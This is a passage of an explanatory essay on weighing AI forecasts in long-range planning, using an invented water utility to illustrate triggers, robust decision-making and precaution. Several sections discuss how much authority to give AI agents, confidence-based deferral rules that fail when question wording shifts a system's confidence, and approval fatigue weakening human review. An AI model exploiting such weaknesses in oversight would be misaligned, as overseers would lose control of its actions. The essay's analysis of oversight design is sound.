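Building time may rule out waiting. The reservoir in this example would probably take 8.6 years to build, so if the managers started in year five, it would open after the ten-year period ended. The land and design work would have to shorten the building time, or the utility would need something quicker, such as a desalination plant. If a late start meant that protection prevented only half the loss, keeping the choice open would be worth 4.

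A forecast of 5% or 80% is also optimistic for five years ahead. In the earlier invented skill curve for bans in a single summer, the system could only divide regions into risks of 19% and 31% that far ahead. For a measure costing 25, waiting for that forecast would save just 3. One year ahead, the risks were 5% and 35%, and for a measure costing 20, waiting would save 7.5. The lead time that matters to a decision is therefore the time it takes to set up the protection. If crews can lay temporary pipes in a year, managers can use one-year forecasts, which may make the pipes a better choice than a cheaper scheme that takes ten years.

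### Reviews and triggers

Planners have developed this idea into a method for water management. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues advise planners to create a strategic vision, commit to short-term actions and set up a framework for later ones. The framework includes *signposts* to monitor and *triggers*, the signpost values at which the next action starts. They applied the method to long-term water management in the Rhine Delta and concluded that it deserves further testing and use. The example shows that planners can draw up such a plan, but not that it produces better results.

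The invented utility's plan might be to repair leaks and buy land now, lay an emergency pipeline if the two-year risk of a shortage passes 20%, and reconsider the reservoir in year five. The managers should set the 20% threshold today. If they waited until the forecast risk was close to 20%, people could argue for a threshold of 15% or 30% depending on whether they wanted the pipeline.

A trigger has to leave time for the action it starts. If a pipeline takes two years to build, a trigger based on an empty reservoir comes two years too late. Noise in the forecasts also shouldn't be enough to set off the trigger. Suppose the true risk stays at 15% and the system's answers vary between runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With a trigger set at 20%, a single run each year would have a 16% chance of setting it off, and the chance of at least one false trigger over ten years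 would be 82%. Averaging 16 runs each year would make a false trigger very unlikely.

Someone also has to do the monitoring. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* treats who should monitor what, when and for whom as a separate design problem. At the invented utility, the team that proposed the reservoir shouldn't be the only one monitoring the signposts.

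Reviews are most useful when forecasting skill is likely to have improved. Monthly reviews of a ten-year forecast would mostly show the managers random changes. They should schedule reviews shortly before they would lose a choice, such as when an option to buy the land is about to expire. They should also check that the later forecasts are better. When Gerlee and colleagues compared forecasts from the start of the influenza season with those from one to five weeks later, one model's value rose and another's fell.

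### How much authority to give the system

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends matching human oversight of AI agents to the risk and reversibility of each action. An agent would need fewer approvals only after it has proved reliable. The paper cites a Singapore government framework that calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond the limits the user has set.

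Earned autonomy is harder to apply to long-range planning. An agent that books travel can show its reliability within a week, but nobody can observe how reliable a current AI system is ten years ahead, and its record on short questions is a poor substitute. The utility should therefore grant authority separately for each lead time. A system with good one-year results could run next summer's pumping schedule, while its forecasts would carry no more weight than the base rate in decisions about the reservoir.

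A detailed explanation can't replace a track record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It answered 7% within five minutes, for $8, and cited 212 sources. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could share a mistake. The 212 sources are evidence of effort, but they don't show that the system can forecast well 14 years ahead.

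The system's own confidence also should not determine when people get involved. A common rule lets an AI system act when it is sure and refers the case to a person when it isn't. Chen and Li (2026) tested this kind of rule in *Probability Contracts*, using 1,000 small artificial problems whose probabilities could be calculated exactly. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for referring the question, so a system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

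In one case, an event had a true probability of 69%. Jev, a commercial system, gave 84% when asked for the probability and 97% when asked to choose between two options. The system would have referred the question to a person based on the first answer, for a loss of 0.10, but answered it itself based on the second, for an expected loss of 0.31. Across the 1,000 problems, changing the form of the question changed Jev's action 33% of the time.

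Averaging the two answers doesn't solve this. The average, 90.5%, has a better expected Brier score than an answer picked at random, but it is just high enough to make the system act, so the expected loss is 0.31, compared with 0.20 for picking at random. Chen and Li explain that averaging guarantees a better expected Brier score than random choice but not a better decision at any particular cost. There was also little to gain from letting the systems act at all. On a related task with several possible answers, referring everything gave an average loss of 0.10, and perfect knowledge of the probabilities would have reduced it only to 0.09. When the true probabilities are diffuse, even an ideal forecaster should handle few cases alone.

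An unusually sharp long-range forecast needs a closer look for the same reason. Suppose the invented system gives 30 regions out of 1,000 a 90% risk of a shortage within ten years. For ten of them, it has found decisive evidence, such as a signed agreement to divert the river, and 90% is right. For the other 20, it has misread a document, and the true risk is 30%. Shortages will occur in about half of the 30 regions. Until someone has read the system's reasons, 50% is a better estimate than 90% for any of the 30. A sharp forecast may be right, but it should rest on a specific fact that a person can check.

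Forecasts close to zero need this scrutiny even more, because people drop protection in response to them. When protection cost 20, three quarters of the expense for C's users came from shortages in the regions where C's forecast was 5%.

The following table applies these arguments to the invented utility. Each row describes the evidence at the decision's lead time. The limits are judgements, and another utility could reasonably choose different ones.

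| Evidence about the system | Easy to reverse (a summer tariff) | Costly to reverse (a pipeline) | Irreversible (flooding a valley) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | People decide; recalibrate before any further use | Use the base rate | Use the base rate |
| No settled outcomes | System may run small trials | People decide, starting from the base rate | Build only if it pays across all plausible risks; otherwise pay to wait |
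| Calibrated, little skill | System acts within set limits | People decide; the forecast matters only near the threshold | Keep the choice open and set a review date |
| Calibrated, clear skill | System acts; people check a sample | System recommends; people approve | People approve after a second, independent forecast and a check of the plan |

For ten-year decisions, the utility will mostly be in the second row, because it has no settled ten-year forecasts from its current system. Backtests and simulations can move it part of the way towards the third. A new version of the system should start in the second row and stay there until it has passed the same tests.

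### Expected value, robustness and precaution

The argument so far assumes that people should minimise expected loss even when they have little trust in the probabilities. Some writers go further and argue that even weak foresight can justify large long-range commitments if the stakes are high enough. *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, multiplies the expected stakes of an action by forecasting skill, and assumes that skill falls exponentially with lead time. If skill falls by 5% a year and the stakes grow in proportion to time, the product peaks at 20 years. If the stakes grow exponentially and faster than skill declines, the product keeps rising.

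The conclusion depends almost entirely on how fast forecasting skill declines. If stakes grow at 3% a year, the product of stakes and skill after a century is 2.7 times its starting value when skill falls by 2% a year, but only a seventh of it when skill falls by 5%. Nobody has measured that rate over a century, and earlier attempts to fit such curves to forecasting records gave very different answers. The essay also acknowledges that its estimates will be too high if the most important outcomes are the hardest to predict. Its practical advice, which is more cautious than the formula, is to keep long-range commitments reversible unless the models behind them have done well on nearer questions, and to give those commitments review dates and expiry clauses.

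In *robust decision-making*, analysts run each plan through many plausible futures, find the conditions in which it fails and look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of those futures, rather than the best plan for the most likely one. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) sum up the approach in the title *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) warns that the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems like climate change.

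The invented utility could compare three plans in three futures. The figures are total costs, including losses from shortages.

| Plan | Mild | Dry | Very dry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs only | 20 | 60 | 160 | 70 |
| Reservoir now | 80 | 80 | 90 | 60 |
| Repairs, land and a later decision | 30 | 70 | 110 | 20 |

A plan's *regret* in a given future is how much more it costs than the cheapest plan for that future. The third plan is not the cheapest in any of the three futures, but its regret is never more than 20. If the three futures have chances of 50%, 40% and 10%, repairs alone have the lowest expected cost, at 50, compared with 54 for the third plan and 81 for the reservoir. The third plan has a lower expected cost than repairs once the chance of the very dry future passes about 17%.

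A diffuse forecast usually can't distinguish 10% from 20% ten years ahead, so it can't show which of the two plans is better. Someone who relies on expected cost would save 4 if the 10% is right, while someone who wants robustness would accept the extra 4 to guard against that estimate being wrong. In this example robustness seems the stronger position, because the forecast isn't precise enough to justify relying on expected cost.

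But robust methods still depend partly on probability. If we add a fourth, extreme future in which the reservoir costs 100, the third plan 200 and repairs alone 400, the third plan's largest regret rises to 100 and the reservoir looks best. Whether to include that future depends on whether it is likely enough to worry about, which is a forecasting question. An AI system may be more useful here for finding futures that the managers hadn't thought of than for estimating how likely each one is.

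Supporters of a third position, precaution, hold that people shouldn't wait for good evidence before guarding against a catastrophic or irreversible loss. In the cost-loss model, a very large loss makes the threshold for acting very low, so precaution and expected value often agree. On the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, the AI models' forecast of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 6%, and the experts' forecast is 2%. A measure that removed a tenth of that risk would be worth up to 0.6% of the loss on the AI models' forecast and up to 0.2% on the experts'. If it cost 0.1% of the loss, it would be justified on either forecast, so nobody would have to settle the disagreement first.

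The precautionary principle helps less when the protective measure also carries irreversible risks. A reservoir guards against a shortage but permanently floods a valley, so the principle of avoiding irreversible harm counts both for and against building it. The managers then have to compare the two harms and their chances, as they would have without the principle.

### Whether human review is worth its cost

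Someone could object that this oversight assumes people have something to add. The evidence on how accurately people make long-range forecasts is thin and mixed, and if reviewers forecast no better than the AI system, their changes will only add noise. With protection at 20, B's forecasts lead to an average cost of 15. If a reviewer with no extra information reversed one decision in five at random, the average cost would rise to 17, losing two fifths of what B's forecasts had saved. That figure excludes the reviewer's salary and the cost of the delay.

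Frequent review can also cause *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many requests start approving them without reading them. Casper and colleagues report that both Perplexity and Anthropic identify this as a serious vulnerability in AI agents. Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users still oversee agents, but differently, by approving more actions automatically and interrupting more often.

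The objection is a good reason for reviewers not to replace the AI system's 30% with their own hunch. It is weaker against reviews that serve other purposes. A person can notice, without predicting rainfall in 2036, that the system used the wrong definition of a shortage, that the budget ignores how much dams usually overrun, or that a trigger has passed and nobody has acted. People also have to decide how bad a shortage would be compared with losing a valley, and a forecasting record doesn't settle that. The utility can test whether its reviewers help by recording the system's recommendation before each review and comparing costs with and without the reviewers' changes, at least for decisions whose outcomes are known soon. If the changes make results worse, the utility should narrow what reviewers may alter but keep their power to stop an irreversible step.

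### Whether better forecasts change decisions

Forecasts may influence decisions less than forecasters hope. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that many policies survive although no expert who has considered them honestly supports them, and asks why one more expert should change that. The blogger's own reaction to two forecasts is an example. Two AI systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. The blogger, whose movement had just put its money and energy into such a treaty, dismissed the forecasts as outside the range of questions that AI systems are good at.

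That may be right, since the question has few precedents. But the blogger could have accepted the figures and still supported the campaign. If the campaign raises the chance of a treaty by half a percentage point, it is worth funding whenever a treaty would be worth more than 200 times the campaign's cost. Low probabilities sound like advice to give up, and people who hear them that way have a motive to reject the forecast, when they only need to compare it with their threshold for acting.

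A forecast can also arrive too late to influence a decision. By the time the invented utility's managers ask about shortages, they may have already settled on the reservoir without considering cheaper options. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that forecasts are often as valuable for the process as for the result, because a good scenario exercise makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. A manager who gets a 30% chance of shortage from an AI system in five minutes misses that exercise. Harford compares getting a forecast this way to having a language model write one's essay.

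This is an argument for involving the managers earlier, which doesn't require giving up the AI forecast. Before they see any number, they could write down their options and the probability at which they would switch from one to another. If they can't name such a probability, they have no use for the forecast. Otherwise, having the threshold on record will make it harder for them to ignore or reinterpret the 30% when they see it.
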